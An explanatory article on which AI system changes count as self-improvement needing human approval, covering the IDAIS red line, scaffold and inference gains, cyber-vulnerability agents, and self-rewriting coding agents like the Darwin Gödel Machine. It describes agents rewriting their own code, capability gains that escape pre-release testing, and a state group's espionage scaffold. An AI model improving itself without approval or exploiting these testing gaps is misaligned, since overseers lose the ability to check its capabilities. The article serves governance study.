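# Which AI system changes count as improvements requiring human approval

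## The approval rule and the parts of an AI system it could cover

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists and policy experts meeting in Beijing declared that an AI system should never be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in October 2023 with the support of the Safe AI Forum. The statement proposed five red lines, which in AI governance are limits that nobody may cross under any circumstances. The other four concern power seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. The red line on self-improvement is an approval rule, meaning that it requires a human to agree to an improvement before it happens.

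Twenty-four people signed, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. They included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao). IDAIS's list of signatories also includes people from industry, such as Zhang Peng, who founded and runs the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. On the second day, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The statement is not binding, and neither company committed to any concrete safety measure when its people signed.

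The worry behind the rule is mostly about speed. If AI systems help build better systems, which in turn help build still better ones, they could improve faster than people can test them. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe two routes to it in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, both of which they consider speculative. AI agents could refine the algorithms they run on and so get better at refining algorithms. Or they could learn through a fixed procedure, in which they generate training data, train on it, and get better at generating data. Either way, governments and safety teams might find out about a dangerous capability only after it has arrived.

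### What the sentence leaves open

To "improve" an AI system could mean to change its parts or to make it able to do more. Either can easily happen without the other. Rewriting a component may leave the system no more capable than before, or less capable, while a setting that allows more time for thinking can raise its scores without changing any component.

The word "itself" is even less clear. It could mean the model alone, the whole running system around the model, or a successor that the system helps to build. The signatories' next sentence covers successors by extending the rule to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". They did not say whether a model that gains better tools has improved itself. Researchers who study copying have had to decide which parts count. In Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, a copy must include both the model and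 the code that runs it as an agent. OpenAI's earlier test, which the paper uses as a comparison, did not require the agent code to move.

Whether the rule applies may also depend on who makes the change. An AI system might rewrite its own instructions with nobody watching, or it might draft a change that an engineer then merges, which is probably the most common arrangement at a company that uses AI to write its code. Engineers might also make the change entirely themselves. The Beijing wording requires approval *and* assistance, so on a literal reading, approval alone would not be enough. The wording also covers what a system is "able to" do, so it could forbid building a system with the ability to improve itself without that approval and assistance, even if the system never uses it.

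The rest of the statement gives conflicting hints. Its signatories measure a successor by its "abilities", which suggests that capability is what matters. For enforcement, though, they ask governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability, and giving an existing model new tools involves no training run.

Later rewordings of the rule have mostly replaced old gaps with new ones. Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the Safe AI Forum, write of a system improving "itself or other AI systems", but concede that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, gives the example of a ban on systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This wording drops the requirement for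 human assistance and adds the threshold "significantly" without quantifying it. The campaign leaves exact definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats, and legislators have attempted their own in some newer bills. The Dialogues have meanwhile turned to other dangers. Their 2026 session focused on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

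### One coding agent, part by part

The ambiguities are easier to see in a real product. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets one of the company's Claude models read a programmer's files, edit them and run commands. It is a good example because in April 2026, after weeks of complaints from users, Anthropic published an account of several changes to it, with dates, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

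The central part of an AI system is the model, a large collection of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a model passes each training example through layers of connected nodes, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are the weights. Developers first do this at enormous scale (a leading system built from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars) and then train the model further. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, usually with far less computation than the original run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Each of these methods produces new weights.

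Only Anthropic changes the weights behind Claude Code, and users notice when it releases a model. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on April 16. New weights last as long as anyone runs the model.

The system prompt is the standing written instructions that the model receives before each task. Anthropic's engineers write it and can edit it in any release, and an edit stays in force until the next one. On April 16 they added a line for both Opus models and the older Sonnet 4.6, telling them to keep their final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus models, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

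Memory is the part that the agent itself can change during ordinary work. Each session starts with an empty context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of file that carry knowledge between sessions. Users write one kind, which holds instructions such as coding standards, and Claude writes the other, which holds notes on a user's corrections, commands that work, and bugs it has understood. The program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's notes into every later session on that copy of the project, so a change lasts until someone deletes or rewrites it. Anthropic describes the notes as context for the model rather than enforced configuration, so they don't compel the model to follow them.

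Tools let the model take actions, such as editing a file or running a test, and permissions determine which of those actions it may take. Anthropic builds the standard tools. Users and their employers add others and set the permissions, often when they start a project and again when something interferes with their work. To rule out an action, a user can install a hook that blocks it, whatever Claude decides, until somebody removes the hook.

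All of this runs inside the scaffold, the program that calls the model, gives it tools and passes its output to the next step. Anthropic's engineers change the scaffold often. Version 2.1.101 appeared by April 10 and version 2.1.116 by April 20, a span of fifteen version numbers in ten days, and each change stays until a later version replaces it. On March 26 the engineers shipped a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program went on clearing it at every turn, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed "multiple human and automated code reviews", so people had approved the change without knowing what it would do. Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause.

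The last part is inference compute, the computation the model uses to answer. Claude Code has an effort setting for this, and users can override Anthropic's default at any time. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long thinking made the program look frozen. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7. Most users had left the setting alone despite the complaints, so a changed default is as durable as a changed prompt.

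InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the weights played no part in any of the three faults. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, likewise blamed the "harness", another word for the scaffold. The faults made the product worse, so nobody would have asked for approval of them as improvements. The repairs in the April 20 release made Claude Code better than it had been the week before, but mostly returned it to how it had been in February. Whether the release counts as an improvement therefore depends on the baseline, which the Beijing sentence doesn't specify.

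### Model parameters θ and scaffold Σ

A survey from July 2026 has a compact notation for all this. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time *t* as a pair:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and Σ for everything durable around the model: the prompts *p*, the memory *m*, the tools $\mathcal{T}$, and the remaining control logic *g*, such as routing and safety constraints. "Scaffold" refers to all of Σ, which is broader than the program alone. Inference compute has no symbol, but a default effort setting probably belongs under *g*.

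Improvement can then take two forms. In model improvement the agent gets new parameters and keeps its scaffold. In scaffold improvement it is the other way round:

$$\Sigma_t \rightarrow \Sigma_{t+1}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$$

For an update to count as self-improvement, the survey also requires that the agent's own activity produced the signal behind it, for example a record of its attempts, a critique of its output or an edit that it proposed. The agent may apply the update directly, by editing its own prompt or code, or contribute indirectly, when its output becomes training data and a separate procedure updates θ. Under this definition, Claude improves itself when it saves a note about which build command works, but an Anthropic engineer who rewrites the system prompt on a hunch changes Σ without any self-improvement taking place. An approval rule that borrowed this definition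 would therefore cover the note but not the engineer's rewrite.

Besides θ and Σ, a working agent has what Ren and colleagues call an execution state, *X*, which includes its intermediate plans, the conversation so far, and its short-term working memory. This state can strongly affect what the agent does next, but the agent typically discards it when it reaches the immediate goal or moves to another task. Ren and colleagues therefore do not count changes in it as self-improvement. A structural update has to outlast the task, though people may still undo it later.

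The same piece of information can fall on either side of that line. Suppose Claude discovers that a project's tests fail unless a database is running. While the discovery exists only in the current session, it is part of *X*. Once Claude writes it into the notes that later sessions load, it is part of *m*, and Σ has changed. A structural update can also affect working memory. In the faulty release of March 26, engineers changed a rule in the scaffold, and the new rule kept deleting working memory. The distinction is less clear for long jobs, since a session that someone resumes day after day may never reach a point where anything is discarded.

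### Two simple readings of the rule

On the narrowest reading, approval is due only when θ changes. This is practical because somebody has to plan a training run, pay for it and release the result, which provides an obvious moment to ask a human. Ren and colleagues describe model updates as slow and costly, with stable effects across the agent's behaviour, and scaffold updates as faster and easier to reverse. Requiring formal approval for each of the fifteen version numbers that Claude Code went through in ten days would either stall the product or lead people to approve versions without properly reviewing them.

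The broad reading requires approval for any lasting gain in capability, whichever part of the system it came from. What a system can do to the world depends on both θ and Σ, so a rule that covers only θ leaves out a growing source of progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the initial run and from extra computation during use, and less from model size alone. The later training produces new weights, but the extra computation does not. Experimenters have also measured large gains from adding tools and scaffolds to an unchanged model.

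The broad reading can be applied only if someone notices the gain. Anthropic tested its length limit for weeks and missed a 3% drop, and the same tests could presumably have missed a 3% rise. The word "significantly" in the Global Call would exempt small gains even when someone notices them. That seems sensible for any single change, but less obviously so for an agent that gets slightly better with each of several hundred notes to itself.

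## What tools, scaffolding and longer computation add to an unchanged model

The more people can improve a model without retraining it, the more a rule limited to new weights would miss. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic attempt to measure these improvements. They took published results on "post-training enhancements", which are techniques for improving a model after its initial large training run, and converted them into a common unit, without running experiments of their own.

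They sorted the techniques into five kinds. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a calculator or a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the input text, for instance by adding a few solved examples. Scaffolding enhancements use programs to organise the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it. Solution choice means generating many candidate answers and picking one. Data enhancements produce more or better examples for fine-tuning.

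### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten extra points on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate how much more training computation would have bought the same improvement. Suppose that a model with training computation *C* scores *p*, and that with the enhancement it scores *p\**. If a model without the enhancement would need training computation *C′* to reach *p\**, then the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is

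$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores as well with a good scaffold as a 10²⁵ FLOP model does without one. The scaffold's gain is then equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation. A rule requiring approval at 10²⁵ FLOP of training would cover the larger model but not the smaller one, because the scaffold adds nothing to the training total. Even if the developer also fine-tuned the smaller model using 1% of the original computation, the total would rise only to 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

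Something close to this happened in 2023 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, trained with roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by common estimates, outscored GPT-4, trained with roughly ten times as much. GPT-4 had only a few solved examples in its prompt, while GPT-3.5 ran inside Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a scaffold that tries several next steps, tests the resulting code, has the model review its failures, and continues along the more promising branches. The search could go eight steps deep, with five options per step and two model calls per option, so it used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

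Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, though there were exceptions. A selection:

| Enhancement | Weights that change | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training) | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | None | Over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
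| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | None | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | About 10 times |
| LATS agent | None | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier that picks from 100 answers | Those of a separate copy that grades answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | The model's own | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
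| WebGPT (web browser) | The model's own | Over 13 on a question-answering benchmark | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Minerva (carefully cleaned scientific papers) | The model's own | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Solved examples, step-by-step prompts and the LATS agent require no training and change no weights, but the user needs extra computation for every answer. For the verifier, researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to grade candidate answers and left the model that wrote them unchanged. Toolformer, WebGPT and Minerva all involved retraining the model itself, if only slightly. A rule that covered any new weights would therefore include those three, and probably the verifier too, however little computation the retraining took. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could exclude everything in the table.

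Davidson and colleagues don't have much confidence in any single estimate. Where they lacked a suitable pair of models, they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. If multiplying the computation by *r* adds Δ points, and the enhancement adds δ points, then

$$\text{CEG} \approx r^{\,\delta/\Delta}$$

On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points with about ten times the computation, and LATS beat a simpler agent by 39 points. At that rate, the gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying computation by 10^(39/15), or about 400. The survey calls this estimate very uncertain because it rests on two data points. Other estimates are too high because the larger model in the comparison had too little training for its size. The survey's calculation for step-by-step reasoning gave smaller gains when repeated with newer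 models.

The unit also doesn't show how narrow many gains are. A calculator helps with arithmetic, while ten times more training tends to help with nearly everything, so LATS did not make GPT-3.5 as capable as GPT-4 in general. The ratio is meaningless for tasks like playing Minecraft or running a chemistry experiment. Without a scaffold, a model can only take in and produce text, so no amount of training would let it do these tasks.

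### Longer computation

A model answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes computation to produce. People can get better results from the same weights by letting the model write more tokens, either in one long chain of reasoning or in many separate attempts. For example, a small version of DeepMind's coding system AlphaCode with a million candidate programs per problem outscored a version trained with about 100 times as much computation that had only a thousand candidates.

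Long chains of reasoning became common after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024. In an article written jointly with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably the same model after further training. The score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the computation of GPT-4o's original run. But OpenAI had both altered the weights so that the model could make good use of long reasoning and let it reason for longer. A rule on new weights would have covered the training, but not a later decision to double the reasoning budget.

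In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tried to quantify the trade-off between training and inference computation. The work was part of a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed treaty limits on training computation. Ruiloba Portilla pooled public benchmark results, grouped the models by training computation, and calculated how many tokens each group needed to reach a given score. To reach 0.70 on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

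Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) in training costs about 1.4 orders of magnitude in inference. The token counts give a smaller number:

$$\frac{1{,}600{,}000}{111{,}300} \approx 14.4, \qquad \log_{10} 14.4 \approx 1.16$$

A gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25, so the smaller models would have needed 2.8 million tokens. The 1.4 may be a mistake for the factor of 14. With the correction, replacing training with longer computation takes less extra computation than the article states, although the corrected gap of 1.16 orders of magnitude is still within the range of one to two that two other researchers, Villalobos and Atkinson, estimated earlier.

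Token counts probably also overstate the computation required, since a smaller model uses less computation per token. Under the usual scaling rule, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training computation. The 10²⁴ models would then be about a third the size of the 10²⁵ ones, and the computation ratio would be closer to 4.5 than 14. Real models often depart from that rule, so this correction is rough.

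Longer computation can also substitute for training only up to a point. In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off as token budgets grew, and at any given budget the models with more training scored higher. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b make a cleaner comparison, because they came out on the same day and differ about ninefold in training computation. The larger model scored higher throughout. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, though the smaller model gained more on the tau2-bench benchmark. The researcher Toby Ord had suggested that longer computation might make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁷. These results make that look unlikely for a single run through a benchmark, but they don't cover making repeated attempts and filtering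 for the best, which is how AlphaCode got its gains.

### Naptime and Big Sleep

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, tested several models, each with and without a set of tools called Naptime. They used Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. In its buffer-overflow tasks, the model has to find an input that makes a program write past the end of a block of memory, and so print a result that it could not normally produce.

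In Meta's version, the model got the program's source code and had to reply with only the input, with no room to reason. Naptime allowed the model up to 16 steps and gave it four tools. A code browser let it look up a function and see where the program used it, and a Python tool let it run scripts to construct exact inputs. With a debugger, it could stop the program at a chosen line, read the values in memory, and correct an input that had nearly worked. The model used the fourth tool to report success, and a separate controller program then checked the claim.

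| Model | No tools, 1 attempt | No tools, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt rose from 0.02 to 0.71. Twenty attempts without tools brought it only to 0.20, so repetition explains little of the rise. The rise can't be attributed to the tools alone, because Naptime also gave the models room to reason and several steps to work in, and Glazunov and Brand did not test these separately. The wording of the prompt also affected scores. When they added one sentence telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find a vulnerability and exploit it, its score over twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Gains were smaller in the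 advanced memory corruption category, where GPT-4 Turbo's score over twenty attempts rose from 0.32 to 0.55 on tasks from which the researchers had removed an unintended shortcut.

By October 2024 the project had become Big Sleep, a collaboration with Google DeepMind, and had moved on to real software. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that the agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The engineers showed the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems. The agent's first test failed because it relied on a module that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent then searched the code for a built-in substitute, rewrote the test, and got the program to crash. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release. The team later tried to find the same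 bug by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, but had not found it after 150 CPU-hours.

Big Sleep is weaker evidence than Naptime of the value of tools, because the team did not report a search by the same model without them. Google Project Zero also thought at the time that a target-specific fuzzer would probably do at least as well. That assessment is now dated, because Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit vulnerabilities.

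### Building a tool and granting a permission

Programmers have used debuggers for decades, but Google's engineers needed skill to build an interface through which a model could operate one. Letting a particular model use that interface on a particular body of code is a separate decision, which may take a minute. An engineer can build a tool that no deployed agent is allowed to use, and an administrator can extend what an agent with a browser can do by turning on web access, without anyone writing code. In the notation of the 2026 survey of self-improving agents, a new debugger changes the tools $\mathcal{T}$, while a new permission probably belongs with the control logic *g*.

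An approval rule could apply either to building new tools or to granting an agent permissions. Developers would mostly have to seek approval for new tools, and users or their employers for permissions. A rule on building tools would have applied to Naptime from mid-2023, when the work began and the tools could do very little. A rule only on permissions would have required no approval until the agent got access to code that mattered, but it would also cover every office that connects an agent to its files.

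A human nearly always agrees to a new permission already, because somebody has to change the setting. That person is usually deciding whether the agent may do a particular job, and may not consider what else the permission lets it do. A permission can add a lot to what an agent can do. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 chemistry agent, built on GPT-4, that synthesised several substances once researchers had let it send instructions to a liquid-handling robot. If approving a permission is to count as approving an improvement, the rule would have to specify what the person checks first.

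### Gains that arrive after release

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI have turned these findings into an argument about regulation. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call improvements that do not come from a better base model "non-model gains". They describe three main kinds:

- **Inference gain** comes from more computation at the time of use. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
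- **Systems gain** comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, prompts and scaffolds. Big Sleep is their main example.
- **Asset gain** comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data on software flaws, expertise held by a government, or specialised hardware.

Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow use as a systems gain, so "non-model" improvements can include changes to the weights. A rule on new weights would therefore cover some of them.

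AI companies mostly look for dangerous capabilities before they release a model, and Goemans and colleagues expect such tests to miss more and more. A tester has a limited budget, and a later user may use far more computation on one problem. A tester also can't try every scaffold that thousands of outside developers will think of, and anyone can copy a good design once it is published. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for cyber espionage. Assets pose a more basic difficulty, because a company can't test its model on secret data it has never seen.

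Goemans and colleagues are less convincing on how large the gains from assets such as specialised data might be. They cite Davidson and colleagues for research in which specialised data was worth a 1,000-fold increase in training computation. The figure probably refers to Minerva, for which the straight-line method gave a 1,700-fold gain on one mathematics benchmark. But Davidson and colleagues themselves thought some of their Minerva estimates were implausibly high, and Minerva involved retraining on public scientific papers. Goemans and colleagues do concede that the secrecy of such assets makes the gains very hard to estimate.

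If they are right about testing, a person who approves a model at release is also approving systems that nobody has built yet. Davidson and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2023. Developers would test each model with the best enhancements available, treat the result as a lower bound, and start protective measures at a capability level below the one that worries them. They would have to guess how large to make that margin, because nobody knows how much later scaffolds will add.

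### Whether the base model sets the limit

Goemans and colleagues also consider an objection to their own case, that the base model may limit what any scaffold or token budget can achieve, so controlling models would still control most of the danger. This objection has considerable support. Naptime raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 0.19 to 0.21 over twenty attempts, and Glazunov and Brand noticed that smaller models had trouble chaining several tool calls together without a mistake. Anthropic, quoted in ProjectDiscovery's *Watching Agents Work*, attributes its Mythos Preview model's skill at cyberattacks to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Epoch AI adds that training thresholds are practical because developers roughly settle the amount of training computation before a run and others can audit it afterwards. A threshold can then identify the models that deserve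 a closer look, even if it is a poor guide to what a finished system can do.

Goemans and colleagues reply that they want to add to the governance of models, not replace it. They also argue that the strongest models are not the only concern, because as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability by building on them, even if the best results still require the best model. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute support the claim that widely available models are improving. On cyber tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. But those gains came with new models, so they are little evidence that scaffolds matter.

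Direct measurements of scaffolds on recent models give mixed results. The measurement most favourable to the objection is in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Many people assumed that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which each company has tuned to its own models, would do much better than METR's general-purpose scaffolds. One of these, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other, Triframe, has copies of the model propose and rate several actions before it carries one out.

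METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. It then resampled the results many times to see how often Claude Code beat ReAct and Codex beat Triframe. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget barely changed Claude Code's result. The comparison may be a little unfair to Claude Code and Codex, because people normally watch them work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

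Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports larger effects. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a system can repair real software, switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives these figures as percentage points. They are the widest gaps between scaffolds, so a typical switch would presumably matter less. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, which means that models may have seen the test problems during training.

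Older and newer models may differ in how much help they need. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% over a minimal ReAct agent. In more recent tests, the gap narrowed. The institute could not tell whether elaborate scaffolds had lost their advantage, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

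Scaffolds still matter even when a minimal agent performs about as well as an elaborate one, because the minimal agent is itself a scaffold. Without its loop and tools, the model could not run tests or edit a file. The extra benefit of an elaborate scaffold over a simple one seems to have shrunk, at least for ordinary programming. This helps the case for a rule limited to weights, because testers can easily include a simple loop in their tests before release.

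Specialised work is a harder case. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold for cyber tasks, without changing the model's weights. It gave the model a better system prompt, better tools and a structure suited to longer jobs. The model's success rate on the institute's development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised one used, so the same token budget would allow nearly eight times as many attempts. A rule that covered every scaffold would treat this change like a switch from ReAct to Claude Code, which added nothing that METR could detect. The only way to tell the two changes apart is to measure their results. The institute did so as part of its work, but an agent that rewrites its own scaffold might make a similar change without anyone measuring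 it.

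## An agent that rewrites its own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a coding agent spent two weeks rewriting its own scaffold. The agent's model stayed the same, and the researchers tested each new version of the scaffold on standard programming benchmarks.

The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. *Goedel Machines* describes a machine that could rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite would be useful for its current goals. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real AI system, because an extra tool may help one model and confuse another. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test score. "Darwin" refers to how their system keeps many versions of the agent and creates new ones from them.

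### How the loop works

The starting agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could show a file or overwrite it, but only as a whole. The researchers kept the agent simple on purpose, so that any improvement would be easy to see. They then ran 80 rounds of the following loop:

1. A program picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working version so far. At first it holds only the starting agent.
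2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new version, the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the top performers on SWE-bench go on to another 140.
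5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

Step 5 removed about half of the children in the SWE-bench run. For step 1, the program gives each version *i* a weight that depends on its score α (between 0 and 1) and on *n*, the number of working children it already has:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

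A version's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its weight. Among versions with no children, one that solves 50% of tasks has a weight of 0.5 and one that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.05, so the better version is about ten times as likely to be chosen. Once the better version has nine working children, its weight also falls to 0.05. The program therefore favours versions that solve more tasks but still returns to those with few working children.

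The AI models wrote every change to the agent, but people designed the loop. The researchers chose the benchmark, the formula and the number of rounds, and wrote the prompt for o1. No version of the agent could change any of these.

### What the agent gained

The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The best open-source agent that people had built around the same model scored 51% on the same tasks. The run cost about $22,000.

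A second experiment used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. Claude still rewrote the agent, but a cheaper OpenAI model, o3-mini, did the exercises. The researchers also ran versions of the loop with one part removed or changed:

| Version of the loop | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
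| Starting agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |

In the third row, the starting agent rewrote other versions but never got better at rewriting. SWE-bench scores still rose by 19 points, nearly two-thirds of the full gain. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from trying many scaffolds and keeping a record of them, rather than from the agent getting better at rewriting its own code. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues reported repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot.

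The Polyglot scores also show some overfitting to the 50 tasks used in the loop. The agent's score rose by 24 points on those tasks, but by 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%, on the full benchmark, which consists mostly of tasks the loop had not used.

The changes were ordinary software engineering. The agent gave itself a way to view selected lines of a file and replace an exact piece of text without overwriting the rest. It added a check for solutions that were empty or changed only the test files, and allowed up to three attempts to produce a better one. Later versions wrote several solutions, used information from earlier attempts, and had a model pick the best. Extra attempts use more inference compute, and the higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the starting agent.

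### Successors that also change the improvement procedure

Researchers soon began to improve the loop itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in late 2025, judges a potential parent by how well its descendants perform, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). It reached 56.7% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, though with a different model, as *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes.

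In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the agent more evidence to use when rewriting itself. It can first compare several of its own attempts, or compare a failed attempt with another version's attempt at the same task. They tested this against the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same small open model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and budget for both. On 60 Polyglot tasks, both started at 50.8%, and the Mendel version reached 93.2% while the Huxley version reached 77.9%. On SWE-bench, both started at 68.3%, and the Mendel version reached 78.3% while the Huxley version reached 73.3%, a difference of only three tasks out of 60.

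In both of these systems, people redesigned the procedure that the agent followed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the AI redesign part of that procedure. Their hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. The hyperagent's score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's.

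Hyperagents did better than the original system outside programming, where the original's coding instructions were little use. When predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, hyperagents went from 0% to 71% correct, while the original system's median stayed at 0%. The starting agent scored 0% because it answered in the wrong format, so these figures exaggerate the difference. After the researchers rewrote the original system's instructions by hand for the new tasks, it reached 59%, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

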